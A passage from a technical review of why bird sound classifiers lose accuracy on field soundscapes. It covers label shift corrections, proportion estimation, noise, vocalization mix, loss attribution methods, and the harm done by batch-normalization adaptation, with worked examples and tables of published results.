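Even after the correction, the local mix of birds can lower a species' ROC-AUC. Suppose a classifier ranks a wren segment above a random segment of most other birds 99% of the time, but above a segment of one similar-sounding bird only 60% of the time. The same classifier has a wren ROC-AUC of 0.99 if the similar bird makes up 1% of the segments without wrens, but 0.80 if it makes up half of them, because more of the comparisons are hard. A changed class mix also disturbs the averages stored in a network's normalization layers, and adjusting the outputs doesn't fix this.

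### Species with few training recordings

Xeno-canto's 675,000 files average about 62 per species, so a species with fewer than 50 is not unusual. Birds of the mainland United States are the exception, averaging over 320 files per species in each of the five collections from there. Hawai'i averages 166, but its files are spread unevenly. The 12 species with fewer than 50 files have at most 588 between them, so the other 15 must average at least 260. Boudiaf and colleagues note that some of the islands' species, particularly endangered honeycreepers, live nowhere else. Xeno-canto also withholds recordings of species at risk of poaching or harassment, so public classifiers lack data on some of the birds that conservationists care about most.

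Scarcity lowers a species' scores in two ways. A species with 50 files appears in one of every 13,500 files. With no other information about a clip, a classifier would learn a score of about −9.5 for that species, and the clip would have to supply strong evidence to raise the probability to 0.5. The prior correction can remove this handicap, but the network still has only those 50 files from which to learn what the species sounds like. If a few people recorded them in a few places, the network may learn the sound of their equipment or of the local insects along with the bird.

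Hamer and colleagues deliberately limited the training data to ten recordings for each species in the New York collection and none for the species in the collections from Hawai'i and from Colombia and Costa Rica. To search for a species, they averaged the network's features over a few example clips and ranked the other clips by their similarity to that average. With 16 examples per species, their small Conformer, a network that combines convolution with attention, had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.75 on the New York soundscapes. It reached 0.77 in Hawai'i and 0.79 in Colombia and Costa Rica, with species it had never trained on.

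Ten recordings therefore seem to have helped very little, although Hamer and colleagues note that the New York data may be harder. Within New York, every model did better when they ranked clips by the classifier's learned weights for each species instead of the average of the examples. The network had learned something useful from ten recordings, but we can't tell how much from the comparison between regions.

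### Estimating the proportions without labels

The correction needs p_t(y), and usually nobody has counted the birds. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed estimating it from the classifier's own outputs with an algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM). It starts from the training proportions and repeats two steps:

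1. Correct every clip's probabilities using the current estimate of the proportions.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all clips to get a new estimate.

Suppose wrens and sparrows were equally common in training, and every clip contains one or the other. If four new clips have wren probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, their average, 0.40, is the first estimate of the wren's share. Correcting the original four probabilities for this share and averaging them gives a new estimate of 0.34. Repeating the correction with 0.34 gives 0.31, and the estimate eventually settles at about 0.28.

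Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two classes, after training a small neural network on equal numbers of each. When they reduced one class to 10% of the test cases, EM estimated its share at 14.7%. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true proportions would have given. When the proportions stayed equal, accuracy barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.9%. The distribution of inputs within each class stayed the same, so the label shift assumption held exactly.

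An older approach uses the classifier's known error rates. Let π be the prevalence of a species (the share of clips that contain it), TPR the true-positive rate (the share of those clips in which the classifier reports it) and FPR the false-positive rate (the share of the other clips in which it does so anyway). Then

share of positive predictions = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)

π = (share of positive predictions − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

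If the true positive rate is 0.9, the false positive rate is 0.1 and the classifier reports the species in 30% of clips, the prevalence is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 25%.

With many classes, the two error rates become a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts class i when the truth is class j. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed this into black-box shift estimation, which solves the system of equations

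C w = μ

Here C is the confusion matrix from labelled source data, μ is the share of target predictions that go to each class, and w contains the ratios p_t(y) / p_s(y) used in the correction. The method works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier if three conditions hold: each class looks the same in source and target, every target class occurs in the source data, and C is invertible, so that the equations have exactly one solution.

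Rare species make the third condition hard to meet. If the classifier never predicts a species, its row of the matrix is all zeros, so there is no unique solution. Lipton and colleagues suggest using probabilities instead of hard predictions, or merging some classes. A full matrix for 10,932 species would have about 120 million entries, far more than the 675,000 training files could fill.

Their error bound applies only when the number of labelled examples n exceeds 80 log(n) / σ², where σ measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the rarest class's share of the data. If that class had 50 files out of 675,000, the bound would apply only with about 390 billion labelled examples or more. With far fewer, the estimate has no guarantee from this bound but may still be useful, especially for common species or a short local list.

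Estimating the confusion matrix also requires labelled source data, which people who download a pretrained classifier usually don't have. EM is easier to use without that data because it needs only the class frequencies in the training data and the classifier's probabilities, though these have to be reasonably accurate.

### When the sounds change too

Both estimators rely on the classifier treating each species the same way at the new site. Suppose noise cuts the true-positive rate from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves the false-positive rate at 0.1. Thirty per cent positive predictions now imply a prevalence of (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1), or 50%. For 1,000 clips, the two possibilities look like this:

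| | Quiet site | Noisy site |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with the species | 250 | 500 |
| Correct detections | 225 | 250 |
| False detections | 75 | 50 |
| **Total detections** | **300** | **300** |
| Missed clips | 25 | 250 |

Without labels, an ecologist sees only the row of totals, and will report 25% at both sites if they assume the error rates from training. Listening to 20 clips without a detection from each site could quickly tell the sites apart, because about one clip should contain the bird at the quiet site and about seven at the noisy one.

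EM can fail even more badly. In the earlier example, suppose noise lowers the wren probability of the clearest clip from 0.9 to 0.4, making the four probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The classifier now rates the sparrow as more likely in every clip, so the estimated share of wrens shrinks towards zero with each step. The correction then pushes every wren probability to zero as well. This failure is plausible on soundscapes, because Boudiaf and colleagues found that their source model was much less confident on them than on its training data.

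Testing for a shift beforehand doesn't remove the risk. Saerens and colleagues give a statistical test for changed proportions, and in their experiment it detected every real change and raised no false alarms. But the test assumes that each class looks the same as before, so noise alone could trigger it. Lipton and colleagues propose checking that assumption by reweighting the source data to match the estimated proportions and comparing the result with the target data. A mismatch larger than sampling error is evidence against pure label shift. However, the check doesn't reveal the true proportions, and it again needs the source data.

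Lipton and colleagues tested their estimator on handwritten digits and small photographs. They created the shift by resampling labelled images, so a "5" looked the same before and after. These experiments support the method for pure label shift, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform in a windy forest, where the appearance of each class can also change.

### Songs, calls and dialects

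A species can sound different at a new site without any noise. Most birds have several kinds of vocalization, including songs, which are often long and used in courtship or defending territory, and shorter calls. Write m for the kind of vocalization. Then

p(x|y) = Σ_m p(m|y) p(x|y, m)

If a species' mix of songs and calls changes, p(x|y) changes too, even if the songs and calls themselves sound the same. This is a label shift within a single class, and species labels don't show it.

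Suppose 80% of a species' training recordings are songs, and the classifier detects 90% of its songs but only 40% of its calls. On that mix, the classifier's true-positive rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Outside the breeding season, when 80% of the vocalizations at a site may be calls, the rate falls to 0.50. If the species is present in 40% of the clips there and the false-positive rate is 0.1, the classifier reports it in 26% of them. An ecologist who still assumes a true-positive rate of 0.80 would estimate a prevalence of 23%.

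Dialects are harder to deal with, because a local song may not occur in the training data. Hamer and colleagues explain that many birds learn their songs by imitation and improvisation, and that individuals of some species have hundreds of songs. The brown thrasher has over 1,000 song types, some of them imitations of other species. Reweighting songs and calls can't help with a dialect that is absent from the training data, and an imitation may cause the classifier to report the wrong species.

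It is still unclear how much of the drop in performance on soundscapes comes from such variation. Boudiaf and colleagues suggest that the variation between songs and calls may be one reason adaptation methods behaved differently on birds than on images, but they didn't test this. A test would need recordings labelled by vocalization type as well as species, so that the mix of songs and calls could vary while the noise stayed the same.

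### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

A better algorithm would not remove this ambiguity in general. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied what any method can guarantee from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They considered three assumptions: p(y|x) is the same in source and target (covariate shift), the inputs have similar distributions, and some classifier of the kind being considered does well on both.

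One of their examples uses points on a line, spaced a tiny distance ξ apart. The source data occupy every odd position and all belong to class 0, while the target data occupy every even position and all belong to class 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets, so none has conflicting labels. The two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable at any coarser scale, but the best simple rule for the source data, "always predict 0", is wrong on almost all of the target data. Transfer fails because no single simple rule works for both.

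Their theorems extend this to every possible algorithm. Covariate shift plus similar source and target inputs does not guarantee success, nor does covariate shift plus the existence of a classifier that works on both source and target. They also examined a popular remedy, reweighting the source examples until their inputs resemble the target inputs. For some pairs of problems that look identical without target labels, reweighting greatly improves the result on one problem and ruins it on the other.

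For birds, the assumption of a classifier that works on both kinds of recording seems reasonable, since experts can identify many birds in both. Similar inputs are much less plausible. Ben-David and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of inputs as

d = 2 · max |P(A) − Q(A)|

where P(A) and Q(A) are the shares of target and source inputs that fall in a region A, and the maximum runs over a chosen collection of regions. The distance lies between 0 and 2. Perry and colleagues could tell focal clips from soundscape clips with 83% accuracy using only two numbers per clip. With equal numbers of both kinds, this implies a distance of at least about 1.3, provided the collection includes the region that their program used.

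Adaptation can still succeed despite these results, and Ben-David and colleagues say that it does in practice. Their theorems concern guarantees over all problems that meet the stated assumptions, including contrived ones. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that adaptation can require impractically large samples even under much stronger assumptions. It also describes settings in which unlabelled target data provably reduce the number of labelled source examples that a learner needs. Whether unlabelled soundscapes help depends on assumptions about birds and recordings that the soundscapes alone cannot confirm.

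### Range maps as priors

Knowing where species live can help with part of this problem. A range map or local checklist provides information about p_t(y) independently of the classifier, so noise in the recordings can't distort it. BirdNET, for example, can use a recording's location to narrow its list of species. The baseline system of Hamer and colleagues doesn't use location, elevation, date or time of day, and they suggest that adding such information could improve it.

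The simplest use of a checklist is to delete every species that doesn't occur in the region, which would remove most of the 78 false detections an hour in the earlier example. This does little to correct the proportions of the remaining species. That correction requires the share of clips in which each species can be heard, whereas a checklist records how often people notice it. Birdwatchers might report a quiet hawk on half of their visits to a place where it calls in one clip out of 1,000. Using 0.5 as the prior would produce many false detections.

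An accurate prior doesn't restore a weakened signal, either. If an ecologist learns from other surveys that the species in the table above occurs in half the clips at the noisy site, adding a constant to its scores will recover some of the 250 missed clips. It will also produce more false detections, because the constant raises the scores of clips with similar noise as much as those of clips with a faint bird.

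Deleting species is also risky when the aim is to find a bird outside its known range. Conservationists use recorders to detect invasive species early, as Hamer and colleagues note, and a strict filter would hide those arrivals. Giving unexpected species a small prior probability is safer than giving them zero. If the filter divides the odds of an unexpected species by 1,000, a faint sound with odds of 2 to 1 drops to a probability of about 0.002, while a clear song with odds of 10,000 to 1 still has a probability of 0.91. This works only if the classifier can reach such high odds, which it may never do for a species with a handful of training recordings.

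## How large the loss is and how much each cause contributes

The size of the loss depends on the baseline. One baseline is the classifier's own score on held-out source data. Another is the score of a second classifier, trained on labelled data from the target. Frean and Marsland (2026), in *Mitigating Domain Shift in Bird Call Recognition*, give the figures for both. They used two collections of New Zealand bird recordings, one from the Waitākere Ranges near Auckland and one from conservation land across the country. The table shows the percentage of clips for which a classifier got every species right:

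| Trained on | Tested on Waitākere | Tested on national collection |
|---|---|---|
| Waitākere | 35.1 | 30.7 |
| National collection | 21.7 | 57.8 |

The Waitākere classifier scores 35.1% on Waitākere clips and 30.7% on national clips, a relative loss of 13%. But a classifier trained on national clips scores 57.8% on the same national test, and against that baseline the loss is 46.9%. The national clips seem to be easier, which hides most of the loss in the first comparison. In the other direction, the national classifier loses 62% of its own score but only 38.2% relative to a classifier trained on Waitākere clips, so which transfer is worse depends on the baseline.

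The target-trained baseline is usually more informative because it accounts for how hard the target data are to classify. However, few sites have enough labelled data to train a decent classifier, so studies of large bird classifiers tend to use held-out focal recordings as the baseline, or no baseline at all.

### The same search in focal recordings and soundscapes

Hamer and colleagues ran their searches, which rank clips by similarity to a few focal examples, in both focal recordings and soundscapes from the same regions. These are the mean ROC-AUC scores with 16 examples per species, with the focal score first and the soundscape score second:

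| Network | New York | Colombia and Costa Rica | Hawai'i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Conformer | 0.87 → 0.75 | 0.90 → 0.79 | 0.93 → 0.77 |
| Large Conformer | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.89 → 0.75 | 0.91 → 0.73 |
| Small EfficientNet | 0.84 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.91 → 0.73 |
| Large EfficientNet | 0.81 → 0.71 | 0.86 → 0.79 | 0.87 → 0.73 |
| Averaged spectrogram, no network | 0.62 → 0.51 | 0.64 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.47 |

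Subtracting these scores from one gives a rough error rate, which is how often a clip without the species ranks above a clip with it. For the small Conformer, this rate about doubles in New York and in Colombia and Costa Rica. In Hawai'i it more than triples, from 7% to 23%.

Larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Hamer and colleagues suspect that too many species have too few recordings for a large network to be worthwhile. More examples raised the scores on both focal recordings and soundscapes but didn't close the gap between them. With one example, the small Conformer scored 0.82 on focal recordings from Hawai'i and 0.66 on soundscapes, a difference of 0.16, the same as with 16 examples.

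Hamer and colleagues also trained the small EfficientNet on the whole archive, including the recordings they had previously withheld, and were surprised that it did only slightly better. A shortage of training recordings therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap, at least in searches that start from example clips.

Label noise and overlap between recordings may both bias this comparison. Focal labels are noisier than the experts' soundscape labels, which probably lowers the focal scores and makes the gap look smaller. But the examples for Hawai'i and for Colombia and Costa Rica came from the same pool of focal recordings as the candidates, so some matches may share a recordist or even a recording, which would raise the focal scores and make the gap look larger. In New York, the examples came from ten recordings per species that were not among the candidates, and the small Conformer's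 score still fell by 0.12.

Hamer and colleagues also searched focal recordings where the species was labeled only as a background bird. For the New York species, these seemed even harder than the soundscapes. They were made by the same kinds of recordists and microphones as the other focal recordings, so faintness and overlap might be the main causes. But background labels are the least reliable, and Hamer and colleagues could not say whether the difference was statistically significant.

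### Separating label shift from covariate shift

To find out how much of the loss comes from changed species frequencies, Hamer and colleagues tested classifiers on a series of datasets, each with one more difference from the training data:

| Test data | New difference |
|---|---|
| Clips from the training set | None |
| New Xeno-canto clips with the same species frequencies | The clips themselves |
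| Xeno-canto clips with Powdermill's species frequencies | Label shift |
| Powdermill soundscapes | Covariate shift |

The drop was larger at the last step than at the label-shift step. Hamer and colleagues published these results only as curves over training, so there is no percentage for each cause. The covariate shift in this experiment includes every difference between the two kinds of recording except species frequencies: noise, distance, overlap, the mix of songs and calls, and how people labelled the clips.

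The losses differed widely between species, which the averages don't show. The American goldfinch lost accuracy mainly at the covariate-shift step, while the black-and-white warbler lost a lot at the label-shift step and more on the soundscapes. The chestnut-sided warbler lost almost no accuracy at either step. For the scarlet tanager, the main text attributes the loss to label shift, while the appendix attributes it to both shifts.

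This experiment probably understates the effect of label shift, because ROC-AUC does not depend on how common a species is. Suppose a classifier detects a wren in 90% of the clips that contain one and in 1% of those that don't. If wrens are in 10% of clips, 91% of its detections are correct. If they are in 0.1% of clips, only 8% are correct. The ROC-AUC is the same in both cases, although in the second case the classifier would be nearly useless without someone to check its detections.

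Label shift can still lower a species' ROC-AUC by making similar-sounding birds more common, which may explain the black-and-white warbler's loss at that step. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the change in recordings affected the ranking of each species' clips more than the change in the mix of other birds did.

### Two collections with matched species frequencies

Frean and Marsland removed most of the label shift before training by selecting clips so that each species was about equally common in both New Zealand collections. Both collections come from unattended recorders, so the experiment also excludes the difference between focal recordings and soundscapes.

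The Waitākere collection has 684 clips from six sites, and the national one has 766. Each clip lasts up to ten seconds. The ten species form nine classes, because the tūī and the bellbird have overlapping dialects and share a class. Frean and Marsland fine-tuned a convolutional network, already trained on bird sounds, on about three quarters of one collection. They then tested it on the rest of that collection and on the test clips of the other, and repeated this with five random seeds. They defined the loss as

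loss = (A_target − A_source) / A_target

where A_target is the accuracy of the target-trained classifier and A_source is that of the source-trained one, both on target clips.

They compared six ways of preparing the spectrogram:

| Preparation | Waitākere → national: accuracy | Loss | National → Waitākere: accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm only | 30.7% | 46.9% | 21.7% | 38.2% |
| Logarithm, smoothing and background subtraction | 37.2% | 32.2% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
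| Per-channel energy normalization | 32.5% | 42.6% | 20.3% | 30.2% |
| Box-Cox transformation | 34.2% | 40.3% | 18.9% | 45.3% |
| Logarithm and background subtraction | 20.3% | 52.2% | 23.4% | −36.9% |
| Logarithm and smoothing | 7.0% | 83.8% | 28.2% | −137.7% |

With the plain logarithm, the classifiers lost 46.9% and 38.2% even though the species frequencies matched. Large losses can therefore occur without label shift, and also between two sets of soundscapes.

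The best method smooths the spectrogram over five frames, or about 50 milliseconds. It then estimates the background in each frequency band from the quietest 10% of frames and subtracts it. This removes steady sounds such as a hum or constant rain. The method reduced the loss to 32.2% and 18.4%, so steady background noise is probably one of the causes.

Measured against the original target-trained scores of 57.8% and 35.1%, the losses still shrink, to 35.6% and 12.8%. The decrease is therefore not due to the target-trained classifier getting worse, which would also reduce a loss defined this way. The exact sizes are less certain because the loss of 18.4% had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the five seeds. Each test set also has fewer than 200 clips, so the improvement in each direction amounts to only about 12 to 15 clips.

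The negative losses arise because smoothing alone sharply lowered the baseline score, not because the national classifier improved. With smoothing alone, the classifier trained on Waitākere clips scored only 11.8% on Waitākere clips, while the national classifier scored 28.2%. The formula divides the difference by the 11.8% baseline, which gives a loss of about −138%.

Frean and Marsland also tried domain-adversarial training. It adds a second classifier that tries to tell from the network's features which collection a clip came from, and trains the network to make this impossible while still recognising the birds. The hope is that features that look the same in both collections will also work in both. Accuracy across collections barely changed:

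| Preparation | Waitākere → national | National → Waitākere |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm only | 30.7% → 30.1% | 21.7% → 21.2% |
| With smoothing and background subtraction | 37.2% → 37.5% | 30.6% → 30.3% |

Adversarial training failed both with and without background subtraction. One suggested explanation, that 700 clips are too few for the method, fits both results. Another, that background subtraction had already removed the differences adversarial training could have used, fits only the first. Mixing recorded noise into the training clips gave limited and inconsistent benefits, and the number of different noise samples made little difference.

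Most of the losses for single species look small, but the scores count correct yes-or-no answers for each species, so a classifier that never reports a rare species still scores high. The fantail occurs in 3.6% of clips, so always answering "no" would score about 96%, while every classifier in the experiment scored below 95%. The clearest failure is on the tomtit, where the classifier trained on Waitākere and tested on the national collection scored 69.4%, compared with 91.4% for the target-trained one. Only about 9% of clips contain a tomtit, so the classifier must have falsely reported one in at least a fifth of all clips.

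Even with matched species frequencies, the collections differed in their locations, some of their recorders and how they were labelled. Experts marked individual calls in the Waitākere recordings, whereas the national labels began as a list of species for each minute of audio, which a program then cut into short clips. Frean and Marsland later corrected those labels. They say they cannot attribute the loss to any one factor because of these differences.

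The data split may also have inflated one of the losses. Clips from the same Waitākere recording stayed together in either training or testing, but the national clips had no information about which ones belonged together. The national classifier may therefore have recognised the sound of a recording session from its training data. If it had scored 50% on new sessions instead of 57.8%, the loss on national clips would be 38.6%, almost the same as in the other direction. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), a study of an African savanna, describes how to check for this problem by repeating the evaluation with each recording kept whole and comparing the score with that of a random split.

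### Scores on BirdSet

Rauch and colleagues tested several classifiers on a wider range of soundscapes. Their largest training set contains 528,434 focal recordings of 9,734 species, and the test soundscapes come from seven places. Unlike Boudiaf and colleagues, they kept every five-second segment, including those without birds.

The table gives results for ConvNeXt, a convolutional image network trained for the study, and for Google's Perch. Top-1 accuracy is the share of segments in which the highest-scoring species is present.

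| Site | cmAP: ConvNeXt / Perch | ROC-AUC: ConvNeXt / Perch | Top-1: ConvNeXt / Perch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.45 / 0.66 |
| Hawai'i | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.44 / 0.57 |
| High Sierras | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| France and Spain | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.69 |
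| Sapsucker Woods | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.62 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

The top-1 figures must leave out empty segments. Perry and colleagues found no labelled bird in 68% of their clips from Sapsucker Woods, so a score of 0.62 there would otherwise be impossible.

The choice of metric also matters a lot at Sapsucker Woods, where ConvNeXt has its highest ROC-AUC, 0.93, but a cmAP of only 0.35. The collection has 205,200 segments for 81 species, so most species are absent from nearly all of them. If even a small share of the segments without a species score high for it, these false detections can outnumber the correct ones. Rauch and colleagues attribute the low scores in Peru and Hawai'i to overlapping bird sounds and to local background noise that is poorly represented in the training data.

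BirdSet's tables contain no matching scores on focal recordings, so these scores do not measure a loss. They also do not show how a classifier would do without any protection against the shift, because during training Rauch and colleagues mixed recordings to imitate overlap, added background noise and included clips without birds.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also uses dedicated classifiers, each trained only on the species found at one test site, to exclude unseen species as an explanation for poor results. Comparing them with classifiers trained on nearly 10,000 species helps to show whether irrelevant species make the task harder. ConvNeXt's average cmAP over the seven sites was about the same with dedicated training (0.35) as with the larger training set (0.36). AST, a transformer network, did better with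 the larger set (0.34 compared with 0.29).

Training on irrelevant species therefore did little harm to these classifiers' ranking of clips. But the test can't measure how often a classifier would report a bird that doesn't live at the site, because Rauch and colleagues removed the outputs for species outside the test data. Dedicated training can also leave label shift, since the local species can be more or less common in the training recordings than at the site.

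### Recent field results

The problem persists in newer classifiers. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) evaluates four recent models, including the second version of Perch, on BirdSet and still describes generalising to soundscapes with overlapping birds as challenging. According to *Perch 2.0* (2025), the developers of that version chose between candidate models by validating them on soundscapes as well as on tasks such as recognising dialects and animals other than birds.

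The New Zealand experiment showed that training on soundscapes doesn't guarantee good results at a new site. *MAST* (2026), which tests detectors on rainforest soundscapes and Mediterranean birds, also warns that supervised detectors can overfit to local recording conditions and then do worse at other sites or times.

One test in the savanna study requires no labelled field recordings. It runs a 24-class classifier on recordings from the Zambezi Valley, where none of those classes occurs, and examines the highest softmax probability in each ten-second window. This probability should be low in every window. High values would reveal a problem with unfamiliar sounds, but the test does not measure how well the classifier recognises the species it was trained on.

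Even a playback experiment can overstate how well a classifier does in the field. When Gharibyan and Krishnamachari tested BirdNET outdoors in August 2026, house finches, Anna's hummingbirds and mourning doves may have been calling nearby, so some of BirdNET's correct identifications could have been of live birds instead of the loudspeaker recordings.

### Methods for dividing a loss between causes

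Statistical methods exist for dividing a loss into parts. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relation between inputs and labels. The difficulty is that we can only compare this relation for inputs that occur in both source and target. They therefore construct a shared distribution c(x), which is concentrated on such inputs:

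c(x) ∝ p_s(x) p_t(x) / [p_s(x) + p_t(x)]

Let R_s(x) and R_t(x) be the classifier's average error on input x in the source and in the target, and let E_s, E_t and E_c be averages over the source, target and shared inputs. The total increase in error is then

E_t[R_t] − E_s[R_s] = (E_c[R_s] − E_s[R_s]) + E_c[R_t − R_s] + (E_t[R_t] − E_c[R_t])

A made-up example with three kinds of clip shows what the terms mean:

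| Clip | Share of source | Error in source | Share of target | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Moderate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Faint | 0% | – | 60% | 60% |

The average error is 8% in the source and 48% in the target, an increase of 40 percentage points. Only moderate clips occur in both, so they make up the whole shared distribution. The increase divides as follows:

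- Moving from the source mix to moderate clips adds 12 points (20 − 8), because moderate clips were already harder in the source.
- Moderate clips have a higher error in the target, which adds 10 points (30 − 20). This is the effect of a changed relation between sounds and labels, for example because sound-alike species have become more or less common.
- Moving from moderate clips to the target mix adds 18 points (48 − 30), because faint clips are new and difficult.

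Giving moderate clips more weight in training might reduce the first part, but reducing the others would probably require new labels or new recordings.

With real data, a second classifier replaces sorting the inputs into kinds by hand. It learns to predict whether an input comes from the source or the target. If the source and target contribute the same number of inputs, each source input is weighted by its predicted probability of coming from the target, and each target input by its predicted probability of coming from the source. Inputs that could have come from either then count most.

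Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, where they knew what had changed. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without information about education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. When they added education to the inputs, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

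They also applied it to satellite images, where domain-adversarial training had failed to improve results on later years. Adversarial training reduced the loss from changed features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels. It had made the source and target features more similar, but those features did not predict the right classes in the target. The same could have happened with the New Zealand birds, but Frean and Marsland did not examine the features directly.

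*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different difficulty, which is that the effect of one change can depend on whether another has already occurred. Suppose that changing the species frequencies alone adds 4 points of error, changing the sounds alone adds 12, and changing both adds 20. The frequencies then account for 4 of the 20 points if they change first and 8 if they change second, and the sounds account for the rest. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over both orders and assigns 6 points to the frequencies and 14 to the sounds. Hamer and colleagues measured only the order in which the frequencies change first.

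This method requires knowing which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two different processes produce the same loss. In one, the label causes the input and the label distribution changes. In the other, the input causes the label and the input distribution changes. Bird recordings involve both causal directions, because the species causes the sound and the sound causes the label an annotator writes down. A full analysis would therefore need to treat the species and the annotator's label as separate variables.

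Other versions could help answer questions about bird classifiers. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses Shapley values to separate the effect of a different scanner from that of different annotation rules. For bird recordings, this would be similar to separating the effect of the recorder from that of the annotator. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups with especially large losses, which would be useful for studying the large differences between species in Hamer and colleagues' experiment.

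Nobody appears to have applied any of these methods to bird recordings, and doing so would not be straightforward. Cai and colleagues' method needs inputs that occur in both source and target. Perry and colleagues distinguished focal clips from soundscape clips with 83% accuracy using only two numbers, and a network that uses the whole spectrogram would probably do much better. If it did, almost every clip would get a weight near zero, and the result would depend on a few unusual clips. Zhang and colleagues' method would have the same trouble with combinations of sounds that never occur in training.

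Both methods also split into parts an error that is averaged over individual inputs, such as cross-entropy. ROC-AUC and cmAP depend on how clips rank against one another, so the methods would need to be extended to explain losses in these scores.

A simpler experiment could test the missing order for a short list of species. Hamer and colleagues matched the species frequencies of focal clips to those of a soundscape collection. The reverse would be to resample soundscape segments until the local species have the same relative frequencies as in Xeno-canto. Segments with several birds would complicate this, because adding more of one species would also add the birds that sing alongside it.

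## Why recomputing normalization statistics and minimizing entropy can do harm

Someone with months of unlabelled soundscapes can use them to adapt a pretrained classifier and try to recover some of the lost accuracy. Two of the simplest methods change very little of the network. AdaBN (adaptive batch normalization) recomputes the averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. TENT (test entropy minimization) usually does this too, and trains a small set of parameters to make the predictions more confident. Both raise accuracy on standard image benchmarks, but Boudiaf and colleagues found that both lowered mAP at every soundscape site they tested.

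### The experiment

Boudiaf and colleagues adapted their EfficientNet-B1 classifier separately to each of the six test sites, using the 75/25 split described earlier and settings chosen on the High Sierras data. They used batches of 64 segments and averaged scores over five random seeds.

| Site | mAP: source | mAP: AdaBN | mAP: TENT | cmAP: source | cmAP: AdaBN | cmAP: TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
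| Sierra Nevada | 56.2 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 36.4 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Powdermill | 50.9 | 38.8 | 46.6 | 33.0 | 30.7 | 32.7 |
| Hawai'i | 51.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 33.2 | 28.0 | 25.7 |
| Caples | 48.7 | 41.8 | 43.7 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 53.0 | 49.3 | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 14.0 |
| Colombia | 46.6 | 43.8 | 45.7 | 38.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

AdaBN did the most damage in Hawai'i, where mAP fell from 51.8 to 30.7. TENT was less harmful than AdaBN at five of the six sites, but at Sapsucker Woods it cut mAP from 53.0 to 20.2. The only score in the table that rose was AdaBN's cmAP at Sapsucker Woods, which gained half a point.

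Poor settings probably don't explain the harm. Even on the High Sierras, mAP fell from 63.8 to 53.0 with AdaBN and to 53.5 with TENT. Boudiaf and colleagues report that no configuration they tried made either method improve on the source model.

### What batch normalization does

Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, and each channel responds to some pattern in the spectrogram. The strength of the response is called an activation. Batch normalization rescales the activations of each channel to a standard range:

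BN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel's activations, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network learns the scale γ and the shift β and stores running averages of μ and σ², which it normally uses after training. A bird classifier therefore rescales soundscapes with statistics from focal recordings. AdaBN replaces these with statistics from the soundscapes, which requires no labels.

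Recomputing normalization statistics works well when a shift affects all inputs in the same way. Suppose a channel has an average activation of 2 for species A and 0 for species B, with a variance of 1 within each species. If the two species are equally common, the overall mean is 1 and the overall variance is 2. If we ignore γ, β and ε, normalization turns an activation of 2 into (2 − 1) / √2 = 0.71 and an activation of 0 into −0.71.

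Now suppose steady noise adds 3 to every activation. With the old statistics, a typical clip of A normalizes to 2.83 and a typical clip of B to 1.41, so B now looks more like A than A did before the noise. Recomputing the mean gives 4, which brings the two values back to 0.71 and −0.71. In this idealised case, AdaBN completely removes the effect of the noise.

### When the mix of species changes

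Take the noise away again and let species A become more common. If A makes up 90% of the inputs, the mean is 1.8 and the variance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.36. The normalized values then change even though every clip sounds the same as before:

| Share of A | Mean | Variance | Activation of 2 becomes | Activation of 0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.36 | 0.17 | −1.54 |
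| 100% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

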